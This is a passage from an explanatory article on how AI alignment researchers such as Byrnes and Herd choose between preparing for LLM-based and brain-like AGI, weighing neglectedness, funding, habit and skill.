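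That defence is weaker on a neglected route. If only a few people are looking for the brain's algorithm, one good idea could bring its discovery noticeably closer, for the same reason that one extra alignment researcher makes such a difference there. Byrnes therefore separates his own work, on what goals an AI using that algorithm would have, from attempts to build one. He complains that people who do the most dangerous research of this kind tend to describe it in safety terms such as "robustness" and "controllability". He believes most of them are sincere but mistaken.

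People's views about the route to AGI also affect which policies they think would help. In 2023, Byrnes thought a pause on very large training runs would probably be good if the danger comes from LLMs. If it comes from something else, he thought a pause would probably do harm, because researchers who couldn't scale up would put more effort into finding new algorithms.

### Habit and skill

Some researchers don't choose a subject by weighing probabilities. Hutcheson suggested that researchers mostly study what earlier thinkers predicted or what already exists and is easy to examine. The older literature hadn't foreseen advanced LLM-based agents, and in early 2025 there were few working examples to study. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Funding also favors work on existing AI, since most of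 the AI industry pays for iterative alignment and no comparable industry pays for research on an AI that doesn't exist.

Herd finds the field's preference for experiments admirable but worries about taking it too far. If researchers work only on what they have already observed, they will think little about takeover-capable AI until it is nearly possible. Agents have since become easy to study, which has solved part of this problem. But agents that question their own goals, or learn for years, are still too far from existing systems for most experimenters to work on.

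Skill can be a good reason to choose a route, though habit is a poor one. In the starting case, an LLM expert who would be 40 times as productive on LLMs as on brain-like AGI should stay with LLMs, even if all the work on the neglected route proved usable. Few people's productivity differs that much between neighbouring subjects, but someone who had to learn neuroscience from scratch might contribute little for years.

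Skill can also keep people working on the part of a problem they find comfortable. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes writes that he finds working out neuroscience much easier and more immediately satisfying than using it to solve alignment. He compares his 2024 research, which was mostly neuroscience, to zipping down a street, and his 2025 alignment research to wading waist-deep through mud. He moved to alignment anyway because he thought it mattered more.

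Expertise doesn't settle which route to prepare for, either. Herd and Byrnes both draw on years of studying the brain, but they chose different ones.
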